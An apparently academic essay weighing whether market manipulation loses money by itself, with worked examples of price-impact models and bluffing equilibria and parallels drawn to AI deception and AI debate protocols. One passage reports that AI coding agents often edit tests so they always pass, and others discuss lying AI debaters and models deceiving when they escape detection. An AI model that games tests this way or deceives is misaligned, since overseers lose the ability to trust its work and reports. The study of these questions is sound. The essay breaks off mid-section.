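# Whether manipulation deters itself: financial markets, learning agents and AI deception

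## What it means for manipulation to deter itself

Market manipulation means distorting a price, or other people's view of it, to profit. In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that anyone who tries this only by buying and selling should expect to lose money. They called such manipulation "self-deterring" and concluded that the law does not need to ban "sure-to-lose strategies" (quoted in Verstein 2015, *Benchmark Manipulation*).

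The view still has defenders, including Macey and Enriques (2026), who describe manipulation in securities markets as "rare and largely self-correcting" in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. Others oppose it, and Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) complained in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* that economists and legal scholars could not agree on whether manipulation is even possible in principle.

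A similar idea about AI systems is that other parties will see through lies, so a capable system will learn that lying does not benefit it. This idea is mostly implicit, and researchers who have written down something like it have attached conditions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI agents to argue over a question in front of a human judge, with each agent rewarded for winning. Their proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they called an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that misleading arguments let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

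More recent work tries to remove the advantage of lying by design. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets two requirements for a debate game. When both debaters play their best strategies, no dishonest answer may earn more than an honest one, and this must hold for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach those strategies. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved that for a certain class of problems they could build a game in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. This work is a plan for building situations in which AI systems would find deception unprofitable, not a forecast that they will find it so if left to themselves.

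### What counts as manipulation

A definition that covers both markets and AI systems has to be fairly broad. Manipulation is acting to create a false impression or an artificial price, in order to profit from how others respond or from the changed price itself. "Artificial" is hard to define. Macey and Enriques point out that courts have reasoned in a circle, condemning trades meant to produce an artificial price and then defining an artificial price as one that results from manipulation. Fox and colleagues avoid this circularity by looking at the trader's purpose. They list the ordinary reasons for a trade, such as having information, saving for later or needing cash, and ask whether the trader had any of them. If the only expected profit comes from the price movement that the trades themselves cause, the trades are manipulative.

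A trader can set out to move a price without making it false, though. *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (Yadlin, 2001) describes how General Motors planned in 1926 to dump shares of Fisher Body, a company it wanted to merge with, so that the deal would cost less. GM may well have believed that the shares were overpriced. In that case, its sales would have pushed the price towards the shares' true value, and Yadlin would not call the scheme a fraud.

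Deception is one means of manipulation, in which one party causes a false belief in another because the belief serves its goal. Attributing beliefs and goals to AI systems is awkward, and the survey *AI Deception* (2023) avoids the problem by looking at whether a system regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs in users, as a result of optimizing for something other than the truth. That is enough for studying whether deception benefits the deceiver, since the answer depends on what the deceiver gains from the behaviour.

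A learning agent changes its behaviour according to the rewards its past behaviour earned. Examples include a trader who drops a losing strategy and software trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely.

### Fires, rumours and plain trading

Economists usually follow Allen and Gale's *Stock Price Manipulation* in sorting market manipulation into three classes. Action-based manipulation changes what the asset is worth, or seems to be worth. Macey and Enriques give the example of a trader who bets against a company's shares and then burns down its inventory. Information-based manipulation works through false statements and rumours. Aggarwal and Wu's *Stock Market Manipulations* (2006) mentions Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by manipulating stocks eleven times with messages on Yahoo Finance boards.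 Trade-based manipulation moves the price through real purchases and sales alone.

Fischel and Ross understandably limited their claim to trade-based manipulation, since other manipulators don't need their own trades to move the price. The arsonist moves it with a fire, and Lebed moved it with his messages. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 already made it illegal for managers to sell their own firm's shares short (bet on a fall) or for anyone to release false information about a firm. For Allen and Gale, the remaining question was whether somebody with no special knowledge could still profit simply by buying and selling.

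Definitions of trade-based manipulation differ in what they cover. Macey and Enriques include wash sales, which are simultaneous purchases and sales of the same asset that fake an active market, and spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. Allen and Gale's definition, as Aggarwal and Wu report it, covers only a trader who buys and then sells. The narrower definition is the right one for testing Fischel and Ross's argument, because wash sales and spoofing avoid most of the cost that makes plain buying and selling a poor way to manipulate. A wash sale moves no shares to anyone else, and a spoofer hopes the misleading orders never trade.

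This also limits how far the market argument applies to AI. An AI system that lies to a customer or a negotiating partner is doing something like information-based manipulation. It doesn't have to buy shares at a rising price, and a false sentence takes about as much effort to produce as a true one. Any money it loses through deception must therefore be lost in some other way.

### How an order moves a price

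Almost all stock trading venues run an electronic order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell stated numbers of shares at stated prices. In an example from Fox and colleagues, the best available price is $10.00 for selling a share and $10.10 for buying one. Anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses the ten-cent difference, called the spread.

A ten-cent spread on a ten-dollar share is one percent, but spreads can be much wider. In Verstein's example, a dealer in Catamaran Corporation shares might buy at $51.24 and sell at $54.00. A manipulator would have to raise the price by $2.76, or about five percent, to break even.

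Liquidity suppliers are traders who stand ready to buy and sell, and who change their quotes as orders come in. Today they are typically high-frequency trading firms. They earn the spread. A supplier who buys a share from one customer at $10.00 and sells it to another at $10.10 makes ten cents. But suppliers can lose money to informed traders, who trade on knowledge of the share's value that the price does not yet reflect. If a buyer knows of a coming merger that will make the share worth $12, a supplier who sells to that buyer at $10.10 loses $1.90.

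Because trading is largely anonymous, the supplier cannot tell the two kinds of customer apart, so it treats every purchase as weak evidence that the share is worth more than the current quotes. It raises its quotes after purchases and lowers them after sales. Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. In the example, each 1,000 shares of excess buying raises both quotes by ten cents. A trader who buys 10,000 shares over ten days therefore leaves them at $11.00 and $11.10, although nothing about the company has changed.

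Impact of this kind is permanent if it lasts after the trade, and temporary if it affects only the price of that trade. For example, the impact is temporary when a trader placing a large order buys all the shares on offer at $10.10 and the rest at $10.15, and new sellers then offer shares at $10.10 again.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that manipulation deters itself may mean one of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

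People who say that manipulation deters itself may mean that it loses money even if nobody suspects it and liquidity suppliers respond as they would to any other order. Aggarwal and Wu call the mechanism the unraveling problem. Buying drives the price up and selling drives it down again, so on average the trader buys high and sells low. The trader also pays the bid-ask spread. Outside markets, the equivalent would be a negotiator who feigns interest in an item as a bargaining ploy and gets stuck with it.

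Or they may mean that manipulation earns something at first but stops earning once others adapt. Macey and Enriques use this sense for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A manipulator who wants to make an outcome look likely has to buy at prices she thinks are too high, and better-informed traders are glad to sell to her. Unless she can sell to somebody else before the price falls back, she loses money. Macey and Enriques cite experiments in which informed traders often earned more when a manipulator joined the market.

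How reassuring this is depends on how long manipulation works before others adapt. In stock markets, some traders look for news behind a price movement and bet against the movement if they find none, but Fox and colleagues note that the search takes time, and the price can stay wrong meanwhile. Honest traders may also pay for the adaptation, because liquidity suppliers who expect manipulation widen their spreads to cover it. Defences can also weaken. Irving and colleagues worried that agents in training might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next liar. In that case deception would keep coming back.

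The remaining possibility is that manipulation loses only because somebody punishes it. In that case the punishment is the deterrent, so manipulation does not deter itself. The economist Robin Hanson, who also co-authored one of the prediction-market experiments, makes this kind of argument about AI. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, grants that AI systems might deceive when they can get away with it, but replies that the same is true of humans, which is why people test for deception and monitor more closely when conditions change fast. He may be right, but his reply supports having inspectors, whereas Fischel and Ross argued that a market could do without them.

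All of these forces operate at once in real markets, so a low level of manipulation in a country that prosecutes manipulators does not show whether the practice would die out by itself.

AI debate is hard to place in this scheme. A lying debater loses because its opponent gains by exposing the lie, which looks like adaptation, but what it loses is a reward that the designers chose to withhold. In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI called Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. She says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one at random from those she counted in her favour. His chance of hitting a lie is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four, and ten independent picks would catch her about 94 percent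 of the time.

Suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If even one of the 50 does not, she loses her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that a single error would overturn her case. The honest debater wins because the rules exclude arguments that take too much work to check. The guarantee also needs a human judge who gets the last small question right, and it covers only problems that can be split into parts robust enough to withstand some errors. It would be a stretch to read it as evidence about AI systems that talk to people without an opponent to challenge them.

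### What the claim asks of a learner

A trader who can predict that manipulation will lead to a loss will never start. A learning agent that can't predict this has to find out by trying, so some manipulation happens even where it leads to a loss. The agent then stops only if several conditions are met.

Manipulation deters itself only if the losses reach the manipulator. In the example from Fox and colleagues, after ten days of buying, the trader holds 10,000 shares bought at an average of $10.55, and the best bid is $11.00. On paper that is a profit of $4,500. The profit disappears when the trader sells, if the price falls as readily as it rose. But an agent whose reward is calculated on the tenth day is rewarded for manipulating and will do it more. The same applies to an AI model whose lies are discovered only after its training has ended.

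The agent also has to connect the loss with the manipulation. The feedback is noisy because prices move for many reasons and, as Verstein notes, many large purchases have no price impact. A worse problem is that the agent may learn something from its losses other than to stop manipulating. For example, if others catch one lie in five, an agent can learn which lies they catch instead of learning to stop lying.

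Finally, a potential manipulator needs a better option than manipulating. A trader can always stay out of the market and lose nothing. In Irving and colleagues' debate game, both agents may give the same answer, so each can always give the honest one. But a coding agent that cannot solve its problem has no honest way to earn a reward for passing tests. Li and colleagues observe that AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass in training environments that are even slightly misconfigured.

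A losing practice can survive for a long time if new people keep taking it up. Macey and Enriques report that about three percent of accounts on Polymarket, the largest prediction market, produce most of its accuracy. They also report that the crowd supplies roughly 70 percent of the trading volume, and that its losses pay for the skilled minority's profits. Presumably some of the losing bettors learn and leave, and others replace them.

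## Why buying and selling back should lose money

Fischel and Ross argued that a trader's purchases barely move the price in a liquid market, so a manipulator cannot create a higher price to sell at. They added that if the purchases do raise the price, the later sales will lower it again, and the manipulator will also have paid the spread. A US appeals court restated the argument in 2001 in *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, saying that it is difficult to raise a price single-handedly and even more difficult to sell afterwards at a price that covers the costs.

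### How far a purchase moves the price

Fischel and Ross thought purchases have little effect on price because shares are easy to replace. If someone offers slightly more than usual for shares in one company, the holders will sell and buy shares in another company with similar prospects. A large buyer can therefore find plenty of sellers near the current price.

Fox and colleagues reply that a purchase will generally raise the quotes at least a little, because liquidity suppliers still have to allow for informed buyers, no matter how easily shareholders could switch.

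Measurements support them. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) followed every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 and estimated how much orders moved the price of each heavily traded stock. On average, an order moved the price by about 0.84 times the stock's daily volatility (the size of a typical day's price movement) times the square root of the order's share of the day's trading volume. For a stock that typically moves 2 percent in a day, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume would move the price by about 0.17 percent.

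So purchases move prices in liquid markets, but only slightly. The small effect may not stop a manipulator with enough money. The court in *Markowski* cites the legal scholar Steve Thel, who suggested that manipulators can profit from very small and short-lived price changes. The argument that manipulation loses money therefore depends mostly on what happens when the manipulator sells.

### How selling undoes the gain

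The unraveling problem arises because a manipulator who looked informed when buying will also look informed when selling, so liquidity suppliers will lower their quotes.

In the example from Fox and colleagues, the trader had bought 10,000 shares at an average of $10.55 and had a paper profit of $4,500. If each 1,000 shares sold lowers the quotes by ten cents, the trader gets $11.00 a share for the first 1,000 and $10.10 for the last. The average sale price is also $10.55, so the trader earns nothing from ten days of buying and ten days of selling.

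Fox and colleagues object that purchases and sales need not move prices equally. Suppose sales lower the quotes by only five cents per 1,000 shares. The trader then sells at prices falling from $11.00 to $10.55, with an average of $10.775, and makes $2,250. Price responses vary over time, but a manipulator can plan on this variation only if it is predictable. Fox and colleagues think it sometimes is, for example around earnings announcements.

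They treat the spread as a trading cost that the difference between the two responses has to be large enough to cover. How large the difference must be depends on the width of the spread compared with the impact. In the example, where the responses are equal, the ten-cent spread is just wide enough to prevent a profit. If the first offer had been $10.08 instead of $10.10, and all later offers had also been two cents lower, the trader would have made $200. With a twelve-cent spread, the trader would have lost $200.

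Aggarwal and Wu studied cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, brought against manipulators. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and Aggarwal and Wu conclude that the unraveling problem does not apply in practice. This is weak evidence against Fischel and Ross, since most of the manipulators had used rumours, wash sales or similar devices to raise the price. The SEC is also presumably more likely to notice schemes that worked.

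The defendants in *Markowski* used only real trades, and they lost money. Michael Markowski headed a brokerage called Global America, and Joseph Riccio was its trader. In June 1990 the firm took Mountaintop, an Alaskan vodka producer, public. It then held up the price by bidding high and buying whatever others wanted to sell. When Global closed in January 1991, the price fell about 75 percent in one day. Global lost a net $1.4 million on the stock.

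Fischel and Ross would have predicted the loss, but not that two professionals would keep going for seven months. According to the court, Global wanted to preserve confidence in the other stocks it sold, so losing some money on Mountaintop could be worth it. The prospect of losing the gain when selling deters only people whose profit has to come from the trades themselves.

### The exact condition

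Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when a trader with no special information can profit from a round trip. The trader trades over a series of rounds. Each trade permanently changes the price from the next round on, and it may also temporarily affect the trader's own price in the current round. News and other people's orders also move the price, but the trader cannot predict these movements, which average zero.

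The simplest case is linear impact, which means that the price change is proportional to the size of the trade. Let p be the starting price and let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be the numbers of shares in successive trades, with sales counted as negative. A trade of q shares permanently moves the price by λq, where λ (lambda) is the impact of one share. The trader pays the price before the trade plus a fraction s of the trade's own impact. The third trade, for example, fills at

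p + λ(q₁ + q₂) + sλq₃

Multiplying each price by the number of shares and adding up gives the total cost of the series:

p × (sum of the trades) + λ × (sum of the products of all pairs of trades) + sλ × (sum of the squares of the trades)

In a round trip the trades add up to zero, so the first term vanishes. The square of their sum must be zero as well. That square equals the sum of the squares plus twice the sum of the products, so the sum of the products is minus half the sum of the squares. The total cost is therefore

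λ × (s − ½) × (sum of the squares of the trades)

The sum of the squares is positive for anyone who trades at all, so whether a trader gains or loses on average depends only on s. A trader who pays exactly half of the permanent impact of each trade breaks even on average, one who pays more loses, and one who pays less gains. The order of purchases and sales doesn't change this.

In the example from Fox and colleagues, buying and selling back exactly breaks even. A purchase of 1,000 shares raises the quotes by ten cents, and the buyer pays five cents more than the midpoint between the two quotes.

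Aggarwal and Wu mention a case in which a trader seems to have paid less than half. On 2 August 2004 Citigroup sold 11 billion euros' worth of 200 different government bonds within two minutes on MTS, a trading system whose rules required dealers to keep quoting prices with limited spreads. These rules slowed the fall in prices while Citigroup was selling. Citigroup later bought back 4 billion euros' worth and made 15 million euros.

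### Why only linear impact is safe

Huberman and Stanzl also proved that a trader can always profit from buying and selling back if price impact is non-linear, permanent and does not vary over time, and the trader has enough rounds. If buying some number of shares moves the price more than selling the same number, the trader buys repeatedly in orders of that size, then sells the shares back in orders of the same size. If the impact per share depends on the size of the order, the trader buys in the size that moves the price most per share and sells in the size that moves it least.

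If such a scheme is repeated, the profit grows with the square of the number of trades, while the total per-share commission grows only in proportion to that number, so over a long enough series the profit exceeds the commission. The temporary part of the impact can have almost any shape, as long as the trader ends up paying at least half of the permanent part.

Kyle's 1985 model, the best-known model of informed trading, has linear price impact. Huberman and Stanzl proved that a trader without information cannot make money in it by pretending to have some, contrary to what the economist Fischer Black had suspected.

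But linear impact can fail to protect a market if the impact per share falls over time. In one of their examples, the price starts at 10, each share bought in the first two rounds raises it by 1, and trades in the third round have no impact. All shares in an order trade at the price after the order's full impact. Buying five shares in the first round costs 75, buying five more in the second costs 100, and selling all ten in the third brings in 200. The trader gains 25, and doubling every order would raise the gain to 100. A rise in impact over time is harmless, because selling then pushes the price down further than buying pushed it up.

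Citing the theorem as proof that manipulation loses money would be circular, because Huberman and Stanzl assume that a market offering unlimited expected profits could not survive. From that assumption, they infer what impact must look like if it is permanent and constant. Measurements are needed to show whether real impact looks like that.

### A round trip with square-root impact

The measurements from Tokyo suggest that price impact grows with the square root of trade size rather than linearly. Suppose impact is permanent and equals the square root of the number of shares in a trade, so that one share moves the price by 1 and four shares move it by 2. The price starts at 100, and each trade fills halfway between the prices before and after it. The trader buys four shares one at a time and sells them all at once.

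| Trade | Price before | Price after | Price per share | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 1 | 100 | 101 | 100.50 | 100.50 |
| Buy 1 | 101 | 102 | 101.50 | 101.50 |
| Buy 1 | 102 | 103 | 102.50 | 102.50 |
| Buy 1 | 103 | 104 | 103.50 | 103.50 |
| Sell 4, square-root impact | 104 | 102 | 103.00 | 412.00 |
| Sell 4, linear impact | 104 | 100 | 102.00 | 408.00 |

The four small purchases cost 408 in total and raise the price by 4 under either impact rule. With square-root impact, selling all the shares in one large sale lowers the price by only 2, so the sale brings in 412, a gain of 4. With linear impact of 1 per share, the sale lowers the price by 4 and brings in 408, so the trader breaks even.

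A cost of 0.5 per share traded would remove the gain from buying four shares and selling four, but the trader can still profit by doubling the number of shares. Eight single purchases cost 832, and two sales of four shares each bring in 428 and 420, for a gain of 16 before trading costs of 8.

### Impact that fades

Impact is permanent in this example, but in real markets part of it fades once trading stops. *Diffusive Market Impact* (Bonart, 2026) models a market in which arbitrageurs bet against any price movement they can predict. In the simplest version of the model, impact declines by 50 to 60 percent. A much smaller decline would erase the gain from the round trip in the table. If the price fell from 104 to 103 before the sale, the four shares would sell for 408 and the trader would break even. If it fell to 102, the trader would lose 4.

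In *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, Gatheral (2010) showed that fading may not solve the problem. Gatheral asked which combinations of impact and fading ensure that trading never makes money on average through its own impact. If impact fades exponentially, losing the same fraction every second, only linear impact meets this requirement. This is because a trader can buy and sell back so quickly that hardly any of the impact has time to fade, so it acts like permanent impact.

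Speed helps less if impact fades according to a power law, very fast at first and then ever more slowly. Suppose that impact grows with the trading rate raised to the power δ (delta) and fades in proportion to time raised to the power −γ (gamma). Gatheral found that a slow round trip, with one stretch of buying and one of selling, can make money if δ and γ add up to less than 1. The estimates he discussed were 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5 and 0.5, and both pairs add up to exactly 1.

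For years nobody knew whether markets at or beyond this edge were safe from manipulation. Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, proved that in Gatheral's model some round trip makes money unless δ is exactly 1, although it may need more than two stretches of trading. For square-root impact, the trader first buys a small number of shares, then alternates between slow buying and fast selling in amounts that cancel out. These cycles push the price up, just as the round trip in the table left the price at 102 although the trader no longer held any shares. The trader then sells the initial shares at the higher price.

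Lee also found a way to keep concave impact (impact that grows more slowly than the order) without allowing manipulation. In Gatheral's model, the square root applies to the trading rate at each moment, and the resulting impacts then add up and fade. In the model Lee considers, the effects of past trades add up and fade first, and the square root then applies to the total. Without fading, buying four shares would raise the price from 100 to 102 whether the trader bought them singly or together, and selling four would return it to 100. Lee proved that with power-law fading, no round trip in this model makes money on average. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) contains a similar result for another model of concave impact with memory, with costs measured on a logarithmic price scale.

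The two kinds of model can predict the same impact for a single large order but different answers to whether manipulation is profitable. To tell which kind fits a given market, one has to look at how the effects of successive trades combine.

### Why concave impact is not free money

The evidence that impact is concave is strong. Sato and Kanazawa obtained 2,299 estimates of the exponent, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a 2015 change to the exchange's computer system. The average was 0.489, where 0.5 would be an exact square root, and the estimates varied only slightly more than they would by chance. The average across 1,293 individual traders was 0.493. Impact is roughly proportional to size only for small orders.

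Taken at face value, such numbers imply that the round trip in the table would make money. Huberman and Stanzl considered several earlier statistical models of price impact and found that manipulation would be feasible in each, even after reasonable trading costs. They blamed the models rather than concluding that traders were overlooking easy profits. The models treated impact as permanent or ignored how earlier trades affect the response to the next one.

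The way Sato and Kanazawa measured impact gives a reason to think they were right. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, so Sato and Kanazawa counted successive orders in the same direction from the same trader as a single order. The price movement over this combined order grows with the square root of its size. By their method, the four purchases in the table would count as one order for four shares, and the price would rise by about 2 instead of 4. If the sale then lowered it by 2, there would be no profit. This fits Lee's safe model better than the dangerous one, but it does not rule out manipulation, because the study did not measure how the impact of a purchase combines with that of a later sale.

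Trading costs narrow the opportunity further. With square-root impact, the profit from a given scheme grows with the trading rate raised to the power 1.5. The cost of the spread grows only in proportion to the rate, so the profit exceeds it if the trader trades fast enough. Other costs grow with the square of the rate, for instance if a trader in a hurry has to accept worse and worse offers. These make fast trading unprofitable but become negligible when the trader slows down. Real traders face both kinds of cost. Lee proved that neither kind alone is enough to make Gatheral's model safe from manipulation with square-root impact, but that the two together can be, if they are large enough.

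Any remaining profit is hard to find. The order for 1 percent of a day's volume moved the price by 0.17 percent, in a stock that moves 2 percent on a typical day for other reasons. Suppose a round trip takes a day and has an expected gain of 0.1 percent. The trader would need about 1,600 round trips before the average gain stood two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for telling an effect from luck. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulated a market in which some round trips were profitable, but no method found them once prices were volatile enough.

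Noise also makes it hard to tell that a strategy is losing money. Fischel and Ross expected manipulators to learn from their losses, but a trader who loses 0.1 percent on average per round trip would need the same 1,600 attempts to be reasonably sure that the strategy was the cause.

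## Profits from being taken for an informed trader

In 1992 Allen and Gale showed that a manipulator's sales need not wipe out the gain from buying, even if everyone in the market is rational. If informed buyers often sell before their information comes out, other traders can learn little from a sale about whether the seller was informed, so an uninformed trader can imitate informed ones both when buying and when selling.

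### A worked bluff

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14, so anyone without further information should value it at 12. Large buyers pay 12.50. Three in four of them know that the share is worth 14. The rest are bluffing and know nothing more, so the shares they buy are worth 12 on average.

Observers see the purchase but cannot tell who made it. To them, the share is worth

¾ × 14 + ¼ × 12 = 13.50

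If they compete for it, they will pay that much, and the bluffer gains 1 by selling to them. The example assumes that informed buyers sell at this point too, perhaps because they want the money for something else. If they all held on for 14, only bluffers would be selling. Observers would then pay 12, and the bluffer would lose 0.50.

The observers who pay 13.50 break even on average. Three times in four they get a share worth 14 and gain 0.50. One time in four they buy from a bluffer and lose an average of 1.50, which cancels the three gains. They would not learn from experience to stop buying, because staying out of the market also earns them nothing.

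More bluffing lowers the price that observers will pay. If half of all large buyers are bluffing, observers pay 13 and a bluffer gains 0.50. The gain falls to zero when three in four are bluffing and observers pay 12.50. So if people take up bluffing whenever it is profitable, it will spread until three in four large buyers are bluffing.

These profits come from the people who sold shares at 12.50 that were worth 13.50 on average. If they had been as alert as the observers, they would have asked any large buyer for 13.50, and the bluffer would have gained nothing. A full model has to explain why they accept 12.50.

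### The Allen and Gale model

In Allen and Gale's model, the original owners accept a lower price for their shares because they dislike risk. Zhao, Li and Xu's *Does Securities Regulation Matter?* sets out a simple version with Allen and Gale's numbers. Many small investors own all the shares, each worth 10 or 12. A large trader may then buy some of the shares. Usually the trader is an insider who knows that the company will soon make an announcement, but not whether the news will be good. Occasionally the trader is a manipulator who knows that no announcement is coming, in which case a share is worth 10.

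The manipulator's profit depends on the timing of the news. Bad news comes out at the second date and good news only at the third. If an insider has bought and there is no announcement at the second date, the news must be good. But there is also no announcement at the second date if a manipulator has bought, because there is no news.

In the numerical example, an insider arrives half the time, the news is good half the time, and 2 percent of large buyers are manipulators. The large trader pays 10.87 a share. If bad news arrives, the price falls to 10 and the insider takes the loss. If no news arrives at the second date, the price rises to 11.89 and the large trader, whether an insider or a manipulator, sells. A manipulator makes 1.02 a share, and the price later drops to 10.

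A share that a large trader wants to buy is worth 10.98 on average. Investors sell it for 11 cents less to get rid of the risk of bad news. This discount draws insiders into the market. An insider sells at 11.89 half the time and at 10 half the time, gaining 7.5 cents a share on average.

If investors did not mind risk, they would ask for 10.98 a share and later pay 11.92 after a silence. The insider would then sell at 10.96 on average and lose 2 cents a share, so insiders would stay away and the manipulator would have nobody to imitate.

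The same reasoning limits how many manipulators the market can support. As their number grows, investors pay less after a silence, and the insider's small profit falls to zero first. When the insider breaks even, the purchase price is halfway between 10 and the price after a silence, so a manipulator still profits. Allen and Gale's result therefore requires sufficiently risk-averse investors and sufficiently rare manipulation. A manipulator also can't increase the profit by placing a bigger order, because an order that differed from the insider's would reveal the manipulation.

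The manipulator in this version knows that no announcement is coming. That knowledge is valuable, so he differs a little from the ignorant trader Fischel and Ross had in mind, and Zhao and colleagues consider "trade-based" a somewhat misleading label for the scheme. They note that Allen and Gale also discuss a manipulator who lacks this knowledge. The insider and the manipulator could be the same person, who usually trades on news and sometimes pretends to have some.

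Zhao and colleagues also show how to stop the scheme without identifying manipulators. If insiders must disclose what they know or what they hold, investors can tell that a large buyer who has disclosed nothing has no news. The price then stays at 10, so a manipulator has no reason to buy. They use this to explain why the disclosure rules of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act would have made share prices less volatile. Disclosure would also avoid one of the problems Fischel and Ross saw with a ban, that courts would have to establish why somebody traded.

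### Why purchases may move prices more than sales

Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, gave another reason why selling may not undo the effect of buying on the price. People who need cash have to sell at once, whereas people with money to invest can usually choose when to buy. Uninformed buyers want to avoid trading against informed traders, so they cluster at the same times. At other times a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price more.

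Suppose again that a share is worth 10 or 14, and that 10 in every 100 orders come from traders who know which. Of the other 90 orders, 60 are sales and 30 are purchases. The 100 orders therefore include 40 purchases if the share is worth 14, but only 30 if it is worth 10. A dealer who sets prices accordingly will sell the first share at 12.29, which is 29 cents above the average value of 12, or buy it at 11.85, which is only 15 cents below.

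An uninformed trader who buys one share and sells it back loses 15 cents, because the spread is larger than the difference in price impact. But if the same trader buys four shares one at a time and then sells them one at a time, with no other orders in between, the purchases cost 50.70 and the sales bring in 50.90, a profit of 20 cents.

The dealer in this example does not suspect manipulation. Allen and Gorton also analysed a dealer who allows for it. In that case, according to *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yilmaz, 2004), the manipulator makes zero profit in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone). This result is weaker than what Fischel and Ross claimed. A trader who breaks even on average has no reason to start manipulating, but also has no overall loss that would teach them to stop.

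Fox and colleagues describe several situations in which a trader might predict an unequal response. One is the period before an earnings report. Liquidity suppliers fear that insiders are trading, so they move their quotes further after each order than they will once the report is out. A manipulator could buy before the report and sell after it. But if an insider really is selling, the manipulator's purchases only offset those sales, the price hardly moves, and the manipulator is left with a large holding when the bad news arrives. Fox and colleagues therefore suspect that this opportunity, though common, may not tempt many people.

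Manipulators can also exploit stop-loss orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price passes a certain level. Traders who have bet on a fall use them to limit their losses by buying if the price rises too far. If many such orders are set just above the current price, a manipulator's purchases can trigger them, and the automatic purchases push the price up further. When the manipulator sells, the price is still well above the level at which other traders' stop-loss orders would sell, so it falls more slowly than it rose.

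Sometimes the order book has few offers to sell and many offers to buy. A modest purchase then raises the price a lot, and the later sales lower it less.

Exchanges usually do not reveal stop-loss orders, and other traders hide many of their ordinary orders. A manipulator therefore has to test the market with real trades, which can be expensive and leaves evidence. Fox and colleagues would penalise traders who test the market like this and then make a profitable round trip. They see no such solution for trading around earnings reports, where a manipulator's trades look just like those of an investor who has studied the company and guessed well. There they would want direct evidence of intent, such as an email.

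Some traders buy because a price has been rising, which also makes purchases move prices more than sales do. Aggarwal and Wu cite work by Robert Jarrow, who showed that a large trader can profit if pushing up today's price by buying tends to raise later prices too. They also cite a study that found evidence that brokers on Pakistan's stock exchange manipulated prices to profit from traders who follow trends.

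Zhou and Mei built a model in which nobody has private information. Their manipulator buys shares while pushing the price up, then sells them at the top to investors with behavioural biases. The model's arbitrageurs cannot fully correct the price.

A manipulator who relies on biased investors has a less secure profit than the bluffer in the worked example. The observers who paid 13.50 broke even, so they had no reason to change their behavior. Biased investors lose money, and if they learn from their losses, the manipulator's profit will shrink.

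### Informed traders who trade the wrong way

In the standard equilibrium of Kyle's model, a trader with good news buys and a trader with bad news sells. Chakraborty and Yilmaz asked whether an informed trader might do better by first trading in the opposite direction. They call a strategy manipulative if it includes trades that lose money, given what the trader knows about the share's value. They proved that the informed trader manipulates in every equilibrium if market makers are unsure whether such a trader is present and there are enough rounds of trading before the share's value becomes public.

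In their three-round example, a share has a one-in-four chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. A single trader buys or sells one share in each round. The trader has a 90% chance of knowing the share's value and otherwise trades at random. Market makers set each price equal to the share's expected value given the trades so far.

Suppose market makers expect informed traders never to manipulate. A trader who knows that the share is worth 1 and buys three times pays 0.864, 0.925 and 0.961, for a total profit of 0.25. If the trader instead starts by selling a share for 0.017, the sale loses 0.983. But when the trader then buys, market makers conclude that the trader is uninformed, because they expect no informed trader to both sell and buy. They charge only 0.25 for each of the next two shares. The trader makes 1.50 on these purchases and 0.52 overall, about twice the profit from trading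 honestly.

So market makers cannot keep expecting honesty. In the equilibrium that Chakraborty and Yilmaz calculated, the trader with good news starts with a sale about 1.6 percent of the time. Market makers allow for this and charge 0.347 and 0.421 after a sale instead of 0.25. The trader then earns the same profit, 0.254, whether he buys every time or sells first. That is only 1.4 percent more than an informed trader would make if nobody manipulated. Market makers' suspicion removes nearly all of the extra profit, but the manipulation continues, because without it they would have no reason to be suspicious. The market makers break even, and the informed trader's gains come from the losses of those who trade at random.

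More rounds make manipulation more attractive because the trader loses money on the misleading trade only once. In the general proof, a trader who knows the shares are worthless buys one, losing at most 1, and then sells in every remaining round at a price that has not fallen. With enough rounds, this earns more than selling from the start, which would reveal the bad news. Chakraborty and Yilmaz report that the result also holds for two traders with the same information, even though each might spoil the other's deception by trading honestly.

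Fischel and Ross's argument was mainly about uninformed traders who pose as informed. The traders in this model have real information and try to hide it. They would make money even without manipulating, so a loss on one misleading trade need not discourage them.

### More information seekers, larger profits

In Aggarwal and Wu's model, manipulation becomes easier as more professionals study the market. The model includes a company insider who knows whether the share's value is high or low, ordinary holders who will sell if the price is high enough, and "information seekers". The information seekers know nothing about the company themselves, so they watch prices, trading volume and rumours to try to work out whether an insider is buying.

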